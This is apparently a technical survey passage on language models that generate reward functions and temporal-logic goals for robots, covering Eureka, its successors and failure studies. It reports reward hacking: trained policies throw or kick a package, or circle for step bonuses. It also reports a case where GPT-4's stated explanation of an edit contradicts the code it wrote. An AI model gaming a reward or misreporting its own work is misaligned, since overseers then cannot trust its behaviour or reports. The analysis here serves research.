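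Separating a sentence's structure from the things it mentions also helps. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) used language models and human annotators to build a set of 28,000 sentence-formula pairs, then trained a smaller language model on versions with the propositions hidden. "Visit the bank but avoid the park" and "visit the kitchen but avoid the stairs" have the same structure, so the model needs to learn it only once. With further training, it exceeded 95% accuracy using less than a tenth of the training data.

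Lang2LTL, the system in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (2023), applies this idea to navigation. One module finds the phrases that refer to places, a second matches them to landmarks on a map, and a third translates the sentence into temporal logic, with placeholders instead of the place phrases. The system handled commands in 21 cities without retraining for each one. A physical robot used it to follow 52 commands in two indoor environments.

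In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) report results for current models. They counted a formula as correct only if it allowed exactly the same sequences of events as the reference formula. They also built a small translator that runs on the robot.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
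|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with places and objects not fixed in advance | 91% | 89% | 80% |
| Formulas with unfamiliar nested structures | 74% | 73% | 66% |
| Paraphrased commands for a mine rover | 97% | 96% | 95% |

For the errands and the rover, the local translator selects answers to fixed questions, such as whether there is a place to avoid and which one it is, and a program assembles the formula. This takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. One of the paper's examples, visiting a street while never entering a parking lot, has the same structure as the instruction about the block and the cup. The nested formulas are harder. An example of such nesting is a rule that every visit to street 5 puts parking lot 2 off limits until the robot gets to house 4:

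$$\Box\big(\text{street 5} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{parking lot 2}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{house 4})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Even the best models get about a quarter of such formulas wrong.

The local translator always produces a grammatical formula, but Schön and colleagues note that it may not mean what the user intended. For example, *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) translates "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as $\Diamond(\text{red room} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{green room})$. Unless "green room" means that the box is in the green room, a robot could satisfy this formula by visiting both rooms without touching the box.

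### Goals for practice and maps for movement

A language model can also propose goals without a user's instruction. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) presents ELLM, a method in which an agent practises on such goals before it receives its real task. At each step, the language model reads a text description of the agent's situation and suggests several goals. The system removes those the agent has already achieved and rewards it for achieving one of the others. One test environment was Crafter, a survival game in which agents must explore to discover long-term strategies.

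The goals ELLM suggests should be varied, sensible and suited to the situation, but they don't have to match anyone's intention. A poor suggestion wastes some practice, whereas a wrong translation of a user's instruction makes the robot do the wrong task. ELLM also turns each goal back into a sparse reward, so it uses reinforcement learning instead of a planner.

In *VoxPoser* (2023), a language model translates instructions into code that builds a three-dimensional map of values around the robot, high where the gripper should go and low where it should not. A motion planner then looks for a path through the high values. Jena and colleagues list VoxPoser among the code-writing systems that researchers have tested on physical robots.

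For the block and the cup, one map could draw the gripper to the space above the blue block, and another could keep it away from the cup. This gives the motion planner information that is missing from a PDDL goal. It also replaces "never" with a preference about distance, so somebody has to choose how strongly the cup should repel the gripper. Since the map applies only to the gripper, a separate check is still needed to keep the robot's elbow from hitting the cup.

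## Writing reward code freely and improving it by trial in simulation

Eureka (Ma et al., October 2023) lets GPT-4 write any reward function that the simulator's variables allow. By contrast, planning goals can use only predicates that someone has defined, and rewards in Language to Rewards can use only terms that engineers have supplied. Many of the functions GPT-4 writes turn out badly, so Eureka trains a policy on each one, keeps the best function and asks GPT-4 to improve it. Later papers on reward search use Eureka as their baseline.

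### The search loop

The first prompt contains a description of the task, general advice on writing rewards, and part of the simulator's source code. A script cuts the source code down to the section that computes the robot's observations, so GPT-4 receives variables such as `object_pos` and `fingertip_pos` but no existing reward. The prompt contains no example rewards either. The search then repeats four steps:

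1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the same prompt.
2. Reinforcement learning trains one policy on each program that runs, and the task score ranks the policies.
3. The system takes the best of the 16 and summarises its training in text. The summary lists the value of each reward term, and the task score, at ten points during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with its summary and writes 16 new versions.

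After five rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring reward function from any round. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, because a search that starts poorly can get stuck. In total, they trained as many as 400 policies per task.

Writing 16 programs at once protects the search against bugs. If half of all programs crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be one in 65,536. In the experiments, every environment had at least one program from the first round that ran.

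To save space in the prompt, GPT-4 receives only the latest reward function and its summary. Each new round starts from the previous round's best candidate, even when an earlier round produced a better one.

### What the training summary adds

A policy's score doesn't show which part of its reward to change. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 had written this reward for a humanoid that should run as fast as possible:

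$$R = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso. The training summary included these values:

| | Start of training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| Height term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

The height term never moved, and by the end the speed term was about 60 times as large. For a flat term, the prompt's advice is to rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. For a term that dwarfs the others, the advice is to rescale it. GPT-4 responded with

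$$R = e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a\rVert/5}$$

where $\lVert a\rVert$ is the size of the robot's action, so the last term penalises effort. At the speed the robot had reached, the speed term drops from about 204 to about 3 and the height term from 3.3 to 1.1, which makes them comparable. The best score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

GPT-4's explanation of an edit can be wrong even when the edit helps. In another example, two hands had to throw an object from one palm to the other. The search started from the benchmark's own reward, $e^{-10d-0.2\theta}$, where $d$ is the object's distance from its target and $\theta$ is the error in its orientation. During training, the distance halved but the orientation error stayed at about 2.2 radians. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term alone. Its code instead amounts to $e^{-12.5d-0.1\theta}$,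 which makes the reward less sensitive to rotation and more sensitive to distance. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%, probably because the task score checks only the object's position. The search kept the edit because it worked in simulation, regardless of GPT-4's reasoning.

To test the summary's contribution, Ma and colleagues removed its individual terms and left only the task score. The average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%, with a larger drop for robots with many joints. They also found that two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 candidates written at once without feedback. They call the repeated improvement indispensable, but this comparison used only 32 candidates, so it doesn't show whether 80 written without feedback would match five rounds of 16.

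### Results on 29 tasks

The tests covered 29 simulated tasks and ten robots. Nine tasks came with NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator, including making a humanoid run, a quadcopter hover and an arm open a cabinet drawer. The other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of tasks for two human-like hands, such as stacking blocks or twisting off a bottle cap. Both collections include expert rewards, written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

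According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, but that figure includes ties. Eureka matched or outperformed the expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total.

The average gain of 52% uses a normalised score:

$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{expert} - \text{sparse}|}$$

A method scores 0 if its policies do no better than policies trained directly on the task score, which Ma and colleagues call the sparse reward. It scores 1 if they match policies trained on the expert reward. Eureka averaged 1.52 after the researchers limited the scores on each task to between 0 and 3, because a few tasks had extreme values.

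The drawer was the most extreme of the published examples. One Eureka reward for it scored 11.98 before the limit, partly because the expert reward barely beat the sparse one. Its code adds up three terms:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+20d} + e^{-20f} + e^{20q}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the handle, $f$ is the summed distance of the two fingers from the handle, and $q$ is how far the drawer has opened. With the drawer shut, the reward cannot exceed 3. At $q = 0.1$ the last term alone is 7.4, and at $q = 0.39$, where the drawer counts as open in the task score, it is about 2,440. Few people would choose such a steep curve. The reward correlated negatively with the expert's reward (−0.30), so moments that scored higher under one tended to score lower under the other.

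Eureka also beat Language to Rewards by a wide margin on the robot-hand tasks, though not on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. Ma and colleagues had to write new templates for these robots, and they generally built the terms from parts of the expert rewards. But they weighted every term equally, whereas the original system's engineers had tuned the weights. They also used reinforcement learning instead of predictive control. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the limits of a fixed set of reward terms than of the limits of the original system.

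The search can start from an expert's reward function instead of from scratch. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, and the result beat both the expert's reward and ordinary Eureka on each one. For pouring from a kettle, training with the expert's reward gave a success rate of 11%. One round of edits, which mainly increased the reward for bringing the spout to the bucket, raised it to 91%.

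The best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward from Eureka. They then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row, while policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single spin. The result therefore depended on a two-stage plan that people designed. Ma and colleagues describe such tasks as previously out of reach for hand-written rewards, but they don't test a hand-written reward with the same two stages.

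### How far "human-level" holds

The paper's title uses the phrase "human-level reward design", but the experiments compare the best reward from a large search with one published human reward per task. If, for example, one candidate in 20 is excellent, a single attempt finds an excellent one 5% of the time, while 80 independent attempts find at least one 98% of the time. The benchmark designers probably tried several versions of their rewards too, but Ma and colleagues did not give human designers the same number of attempts. They retrained with each winning reward five times, which removes some of the luck from the result but keeps the advantage of choosing among many candidates.

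The search also needs a task score, which someone has to write. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' scores, which sometimes don't match the task descriptions. The kettle task is described as using the hands to pour water into a bucket, but its score only measures whether the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket. The two door-closing tasks are described as opening a closed door, but their score rewards a small distance between the handles, which presumably means a closed door. GPT-4 is given the description, but the search keeps whatever scores well, even when the score conflicts with the description.

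Some later systems obtain the score in other ways. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, a language model derives the performance measures from the task description. This saves the engineer work, but if the model misinterprets the description, the same mistake can enter both the reward and the score meant to detect it. *REvolve* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with people's judgements of the trained behaviours, which it converts into Elo ratings like those used to rank chess players. This suits tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is partly a matter of opinion.

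Another limitation is that Ma and colleagues trained the policies for their main results with only one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Booth and colleagues found that rewards transfer poorly between algorithms, so Eureka's might do worse with another one. The benchmark designers had tuned PPO's settings to make the expert rewards work well, and Ma and colleagues left those settings unchanged. This favoured the expert rewards, yet they mostly failed to beat Eureka's. However, Eureka's search could adapt its rewards to the same settings over hundreds of training runs.

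Later tests by other groups found more modest results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, ran Eureka with DeepSeek-V3. It averaged 46.6% success on the 20 two-handed tasks, compared with 45.9% for the expert rewards. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, ran Eureka with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Its normalised score on seven Isaac Gym tasks averaged 0.63, where the expert rewards score 1. On three of the two-handed tasks, it reached less than half of the experts' success rate, even with 512 candidates. GPT-4o raised the Isaac Gym average to 2.00, but the experts stayed ahead on the two running tasks. "Human-level" is a fair description of Eureka's average on these benchmarks when it has a strong language model. But the expert rewards are a weak baseline, since they fail more than half the time on the two-handed tasks.

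### A person's comments in place of the summary

For behaviour that no formula captures, Ma and colleagues replaced the training summary with comments from a person. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and the person watched the trained humanoid and described the problem in everyday language. The aim was natural running:

1. The first humanoid moved by jumping forward from a squat. The person asked for running.
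2. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. The person asked for upright running.
3. The third hopped on one foot. The person asked for upright running again.
4. The fourth reward no longer contained the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked GPT-4 to put it back.

A term GPT-4 added to the code "for alternating leg movements" may explain the hopping. It rewards the difference between two joint readings at a single moment, so a robot that holds one leg up the whole time could get the reward too. GPT-4 also rewrites the whole function each time and can lose a part that worked, as it did with the penalty missing from the fourth round.

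Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had no part in the research a video of this humanoid and one of the humanoid from the automatic search, in random order. A large majority preferred this humanoid, although it ran a bit slower. The study compares only one pair of policies, but it shows that the reward with the highest task score can produce a gait that people like less. Some later systems use a vision-language model in place of the person watching the video.

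### Better search: weights, memory and reuse

Yang and colleagues studied why Eureka's search sometimes makes performance worse, which they report happened in 23% of cases on the Isaac Gym tasks. In three-quarters of those cases, the language model had changed only the weights and other numbers in the reward function, not its terms. On one task it kept switching between the same few settings without making progress.

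Their system, URDP, therefore has the language model propose the reward terms and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the numbers. Bayesian optimisation is a standard numerical method that builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to test. When Yang and colleagues had the language model tune the numbers too, keeping everything else the same, results got worse.

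URDP also reduces the number of candidates before any training. It asks the language model for several different rewards and measures how unusual each term is:

$$U(r) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of candidates with a nearly identical term}}{\text{number of candidates}}$$

URDP measures a reward term's uncertainty as the share of candidate reward functions that lack it. If 12 of 16 candidates reward closeness to the handle, that term has an uncertainty of 0.25, while a term that appears in only one has an uncertainty of about 0.94. URDP drops candidates whose terms duplicate another candidate's, and also uses the uncertainty scores to guide the tuning. Human experts had often not used the terms with an uncertainty above 0.9, but removing those terms made the trained policies worse. On average, URDP needed about half as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best reward.

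Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*, likewise separate the structure of a reward from its parameters. Their system keeps a population of reward functions made up of modules it can recombine, then adjusts the parameters in a separate step. They report that it beat strong baselines in both efficiency and quality, as well as human-designed rewards.

RF-Agent tackles the short memory. It stores every reward function it has tried in a tree, where each new reward branches off from the one it modifies. To decide which reward to develop next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Starting from the root, the search moves at each level to the branch with the highest value of

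$$\tilde{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + \sigma(v)\right)$$

$\tilde{Q}$ is based on the scores of that reward and its descendants, rescaled to between 0 and 1. $N$ counts how often the search has visited the branch, and $\sigma(v)$ is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search goes on. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the parent has had 20 visits, and the model's estimates are equal. A branch with $\tilde{Q} = 0.9$ and ten visits gets 1.29, while a branch with $\tilde{Q} = 0.2$ and one visit gets 1.43. The search tries the less-visited branch first, whereas Eureka would have discarded it.

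The language model then receives one of five kinds of instruction: change the structure of the chosen reward, change its numbers, combine it with other high-scoring rewards, continue the line of edits that led to it, or write something different from the rewards already in the tree. When Gao and colleagues removed any one kind of instruction, performance dropped.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep parts of a reward function from being lost during revision. The system keeps a pool of named reward terms, each with a description and its own code, and builds every reward as a weighted sum of terms from the pool. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual terms without changing the rest. The weights depend partly on the model's judgement and partly on how closely each term's value followed the task score during training. If every new version does clearly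 worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

Two other papers extend the memory. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) records in a table how often past rewards used each simulator variable and how often they succeeded. *R²E* (2026) gives the language model separate roles for exploring, cautiously refining and evolving rewards, and keeps the best rewards from all rounds as references. The paper leaves the use of failed rewards to future work.

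### Progress functions

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid the search altogether. In one interaction, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It also writes a function that identifies the current subtask and a function $\Phi(s)$ that measures progress through the whole task. The reward is

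$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{bonus for success}$$

This is potential-based shaping in which the language model supplies the potential, so a poor progress function can slow learning but does not change which policy is best. An engineer still has to define success. The policy also receives an encoded description of the current subtask, which helped it on unfamiliar tasks.

On two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, this method succeeded nearly every time, while all the compared methods, including Text2Reward and expert rewards, succeeded less than 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the robot for its progress directly, without subtracting the previous value. The total reward kept rising during training, but the success rate rose and then fell, likely for the same reason as with the gripper that earned a point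 for every grasp.

### How large the gains are

The table gives each method's gain in average score over Eureka, as measured by the researchers who proposed the method.

| Method | Language model | Tasks | Policies trained per search | Gain over Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka (2023) | GPT-4 | 29 | 80, with five restarts | – |
| URDP (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 35 | 32 to 58 to reach its best reward (Eureka: 69 to 99) | 113% on Isaac Gym, 45% on Bi-DexHands, 76% on ManiSkill2 |
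| RF-Agent (2026) | GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 80 | 170% |
| RF-Agent (2026) | GPT-4o | 7 | 80 | 34% |
| MLREF (August 2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17 | 81 | 54% on seven tasks, 7% on ten |
| Progress functions (October 2026) | GPT-4o | Meta-World and ManiSkill | 1, without a search | No comparison with Eureka |

Yang and colleagues report a 132% gain for URDP on Isaac Gym in their text, but the averages in their results, 3.42 and 1.61, give 113%. RF-Agent also did better than Eureka on ten two-handed tasks, where both methods trained 512 policies.

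The large percentages on Isaac Gym depend heavily on the drawer. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the expert reward opened it 11% of the time and the sparse reward 4%. The normalised score divides by this difference of 7 points, so a policy that opens the drawer 79% of the time scores almost 11. Ma and colleagues capped such values at 3, but the averages for RF-Agent and MLREF have no cap. Leaving out the drawer changes the picture:

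| Comparison | All seven tasks: Eureka / later method | Without the drawer: Eureka / later method |
|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 / 1.70 | 0.83 / 1.25 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.00 / 2.68 | 1.19 / 1.34 |
| RF-Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 / 2.63 | 1.64 / 1.49 |
| MLREF, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 / 3.29 | 1.64 / 1.56 |

Tree search is a clear improvement with the weakest model, but its lead shrinks to about 12% with GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain Eureka outperforms both later methods on the remaining six tasks, but MLREF opened the drawer almost every time, compared with 40% for Eureka. On the ten two-handed tasks, Liu and colleagues found Eureka best on five, RF-Agent on three and MLREF on two. MLREF's higher average there comes mostly from lifting a pot and stacking blocks. Many of these results varied widely between training runs, so small differences mean little.

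The choice of language model may matter more than the choice of search method. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o, MLREF kept 41% of its performance on three test tasks. It kept 73% when they removed the pool of terms, and 53% when they removed the steps in which the model reflects on the task and the results.

### The cost of searching

One Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors, high-end data-centre hardware in 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for a Meta-World task in about an hour on four consumer graphics cards, with five copies running at once. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent finds better rewards for the same number of training runs but does not reduce that number.

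Some researchers try to reduce the training needed to test each candidate reward. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) describes a system that blends the best earlier policies with random ones and continues training from there, instead of training every policy from scratch. Each new reward only has to improve the existing policy, so the system doesn't look for a reward that works from any starting point. In *LaRes*, the candidates share one store of recorded experience, so data collected under one reward can help train policies for the others.

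All these searches run in simulation, where a failed candidate wastes only computing time. DrEureka later extended the approach to physical robots. Most of the searches stop after a fixed number of rounds, and *R²E* lists a principled stopping rule as an open problem.

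## When the robot earns the reward but does not do what was asked

Lee and colleagues asked a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards delivered the package by kicking or throwing it. The benchmark counted these deliveries as successes because its test checks only where the package ends up.

Three faults can cause a result like this. The reward may omit part of the instruction, such as keeping contact. The policy may exploit the reward, for example by repeatedly grasping and dropping a block to collect a bonus. Or the task score may not capture the difference between what the person wanted and what the robot did.

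When a robot exploits a flaw in its reward function, you can usually tell by comparing the reward with the task score, because the reward rises while the score stays low. If the reward function leaves out part of the task, this comparison helps only if the task score measures that part. When the score leaves it out too, both numbers look good, and someone has to watch the robot to notice the problem.

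### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang et al., May 2026) examines why generated rewards fail. Its main tests used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment gives a reward only for reaching the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote code that added intermediate rewards, and PPO trained the agent on the combined reward.

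The most damaging fault was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps earned 1 point, the most that MiniGrid gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts.

In a milder case, the reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. Agents succeeded 29% of the time after a short training run. Haiku then removed the reward for holding the key and experimented with rewards for crossing the grid. After three revisions, agents succeeded 99% of the time after a full training run.

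The other common fault was misreading the simulator's interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 means "turn left", 1 means "turn right" and 2 means "move forward". Some generated code got these numbers wrong, and some read variables that the simulator does not guarantee. Code with the wrong numbers can run without an error message and still reward the wrong action.

These mistakes came from a prompt that only summarised the interface. When the prompt listed all seven actions and every available variable, the initial and final functions all passed an automatic check for undocumented variables and invalid action numbers. That check would still miss code that rewards turning left (action 0) as if it were moving, because 0 is a valid action number.

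### What refinement added

To repair faulty rewards, the researchers trained each agent for 500 attempts and had a program compare the average reward with the success rate. The program warned of reward hacking if the reward was above 0.5 but success was below 20%. If the reward was below 0.1 and success was below 10%, it warned that the bonuses might be too weak. Haiku received the warning with its old code and wrote a new version, up to three times. The table gives average success over ten runs, at the end of a full training run.

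| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement beat the hand-written reward by a wide margin on KeyCorridor, where the agent has to fetch a key from a room off a corridor. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no added reward. On three other grid tasks, no method succeeded more than 8% of the time.

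The one-shot average for DoorKey combines rewards that work with rewards that fail, and the standard deviation is 47 percentage points. To find the source of this variation, Wang and colleagues trained five agents on each of five generated rewards. The choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation on DoorKey, and luck in training accounted for almost none. The reward's share was 50% on KeyCorridor, 19% on a simple reaching arm, and 7% on a one-legged hopping robot. These shares are rough because each task had only 25 runs (the interval for KeyCorridor is 0 to 90%), but they suggest that a better reward would help much less on the arm and the hopping robot.

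The next question is which part of the feedback helped. The researchers removed it piece by piece:

| What Haiku received for its revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about this reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the gain on KeyCorridor came from the fixed list, which is the same for every reward. The last two rows differ too little, given the variation between runs, to show that the specific warnings matter. Some of these warnings were false alarms. Switching off the warning about reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, although that test had only three runs per version.

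If a fixed list provides most of the benefit, it could go into the first prompt. In a stricter comparison, the model therefore had the list and the full interface description from the start, and refinement began from the same first reward.

| Model | Task | First reward | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
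| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against refinement because the test had little chance of finding an effect. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. With only four runs changed, this kind of test cannot give a p-value below 0.125, so the result would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05 even without the correction.

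A small search did about as well. Haiku wrote two rewards, kept the better one and revised it twice without any warnings, using the same number of model calls and training attempts. The success rates were 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, and the differences were again within the noise. So a full description of the interface and a list of known mistakes are worth putting in the prompt, but it is still unclear whether adding automatic diagnosis helps further.

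A wrong diagnosis can make a reward worse. The simulated locomotion tasks have no test for success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside an average reward of around 2,000. It reported reward hacking in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the reward. The researchers then replaced this check with one that follows the trend of the reward during training. This stopped the false alarms, but the scores stayed close to those from the one-shot reward. A two-legged runner scored 2,215, compared with 2,190 for the one-shot reward, and the hopping robot scored 472, compared with 485. The hopping robot scored 882 when trained for longer on the simulator's own reward.

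### Reviewing the video instead of the numbers

All these diagnoses depend on a task score that covers the whole instruction. DoorKey has such a score because the task is only to reach the goal, but the package task lacks one. Nobody can tell from a numerical summary whether the robot threw or pushed the package if both actions end with it on the target.

Lee and colleagues built Reward Design Agent (June 2026) to look at the behaviour itself. A vision-language model, GPT-5, does both the reviewing and the writing in each of five rounds:

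1. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes several reward functions with terms for the subtasks.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward function.
3. GPT-5 receives images from three attempts by each policy. It scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains each score.
4. The reward with the highest average score goes forward. GPT-5 may reword a subtask whose wording let the wrong behaviour through, and then writes new rewards based on the explanations.

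In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package and shoved it along. GPT-5 gave half marks for the subtask of placing both hands on the rear face and noted that hand contact was weak. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the package throughout the push. It also changed the reward for forward motion to

$$r_{\text{forward}} = \left(1 - e^{-v}\right)\cdot \min(c_L, c_R)$$

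where $v$ is the package's speed towards the target, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ are contact scores between 0 and 1 for the left and right hands. Before the change, a package moving at half a metre per second earned 0.39 however the robot moved it. Now it earns nothing unless both hands have a contact score above zero.

The contact scores, however, measure how close each hand is to the centre of the package's rear face, not whether it touches the package. Under the published code, two hands hovering 2 centimetres behind the centre score about 0.89, while two palms flat on the package, each 20 centimetres from the centre, score about 0.36. A policy could therefore earn more by holding its hands together near the package and pushing with its torso than by pushing properly. The review may not catch this, because GPT-5 is prompted to support its scores with the values of the reward terms as well as the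 images, so a misleading contact term would count as evidence of contact.

For the final evaluation, a different model, GPT-4.1, rated videos of the trained policies from 1 to 5 on how well the robot followed the instruction. The researchers converted the ratings to an alignment rate between 0 and 1. The success rate comes from the simulator.

| Reward | 12 tabletop tasks: alignment / success | 4 humanoid tasks: alignment / success |
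|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, dense | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |

In this comparison, Eureka also used GPT-5 and had the same training budget. It came close to Reward Design Agent on the short tabletop tasks, although only Reward Design Agent learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often but followed the instructions much less closely. On the package task, Reward Design Agent reached 100% success early in its search, when its alignment rate was just 0.30, and later rounds raised alignment to 0.68. Eureka ended with an alignment rate of 0.28, and the hand-written reward with 0.08.

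That last figure is too low for the scaling the paper describes. Dividing a 1-to-5 rating by 5 cannot give less than 0.2, so the researchers must have scaled at least some of the ratings another way. The ranking of the methods is probably reliable, but the exact gaps between them are less so.

An ablation on the charger and package tasks gives firmer evidence that the video review helps. Adding the review to a version of Eureka that continued training from earlier policies raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. It also raised the success rate, which does not depend on a model's judgment, from 0.55 to 0.83. Then adding the subtasks raised the success rate to 1.0 but left alignment almost unchanged, at 0.84.

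The review does not resolve conflicts between subtasks. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it at the hoop. The search also takes a lot of computing time, 240 to 360 GPU hours for one humanoid task.

### Gaits that are easier to recognise than to define

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) applied video review to styles of movement. A four-legged robot told to trot should move diagonally opposite legs together. If the reward depends mostly on forward motion, the robot may instead pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones.

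ROOT, from October 2026, keeps every experiment in a tree, as RF-Agent does, but stores a description of the robot's behaviour with each reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes these descriptions from videos of the robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then takes three roles in turn, proposing a change to one of the stored rewards, criticising the proposal in light of earlier attempts, and settling on a plan for the next reward. Because partial successes stay in the tree, the search can return to one if later changes make things worse. If a description conflicts with measured speed or survival, the prompt instructs Claude to go by the measurements.

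The researchers compared ROOT with five other systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. These included CARD, which revises reward code using training feedback and comparisons between attempts, and LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences between recorded movements. LAPP normally adds its preferences to a hand-written reward, which the researchers removed for this test.

They measured accuracy from the simulator's data, using a different formula for each kind of gait. Three vision-language models also rated posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5. Each cell shows accuracy, then the average rating. The trot, pace and canter are for a simulated Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot. The other two tasks are for a simpler four-legged figure called Ant.

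| Task | Eureka | Text2Reward | Language to Rewards | CARD | LAPP | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 79.6% / 4.67 | 78.1% / 4.50 | 9.8% / 4.61 | 79.5% / 4.67 | 0.0% / 3.94 | 86.8% / 4.67 |
| Pace | 74.9% / 4.56 | 77.5% / 4.39 | 13.7% / 4.39 | 76.1% / 4.50 | 7.5% / 4.17 | 78.4% / 4.50 |
| Canter | 0.8% / 2.78 | 67.8% / 2.72 | 1.4% / 2.22 | 19.1% / 3.50 | 70.8% / 3.22 | 70.5% / 3.61 |
| Crab-crawl | 1.8% / 2.56 | 65.2% / 2.72 | 32.3% / 3.67 | 1.4% / 2.56 | 31.2% / 3.39 | 47.7% / 4.44 |
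| Spider-creep | 1.0% / 2.06 | 15.9% / 3.56 | 35.0% / 3.56 | 12.6% / 1.17 | 54.4% / 3.89 | 35.5% / 3.89 |

ROOT comes first or second on every task, including two running tasks not in the table, and no other system does well on all of them. ROOT has the highest accuracy on the trot and the pace. LAPP matches it on the canter and is well ahead of it on the spider-creep, and Text2Reward is well ahead of it on the crab-crawl. The evaluation covers one selected policy per system and task, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the whole search.

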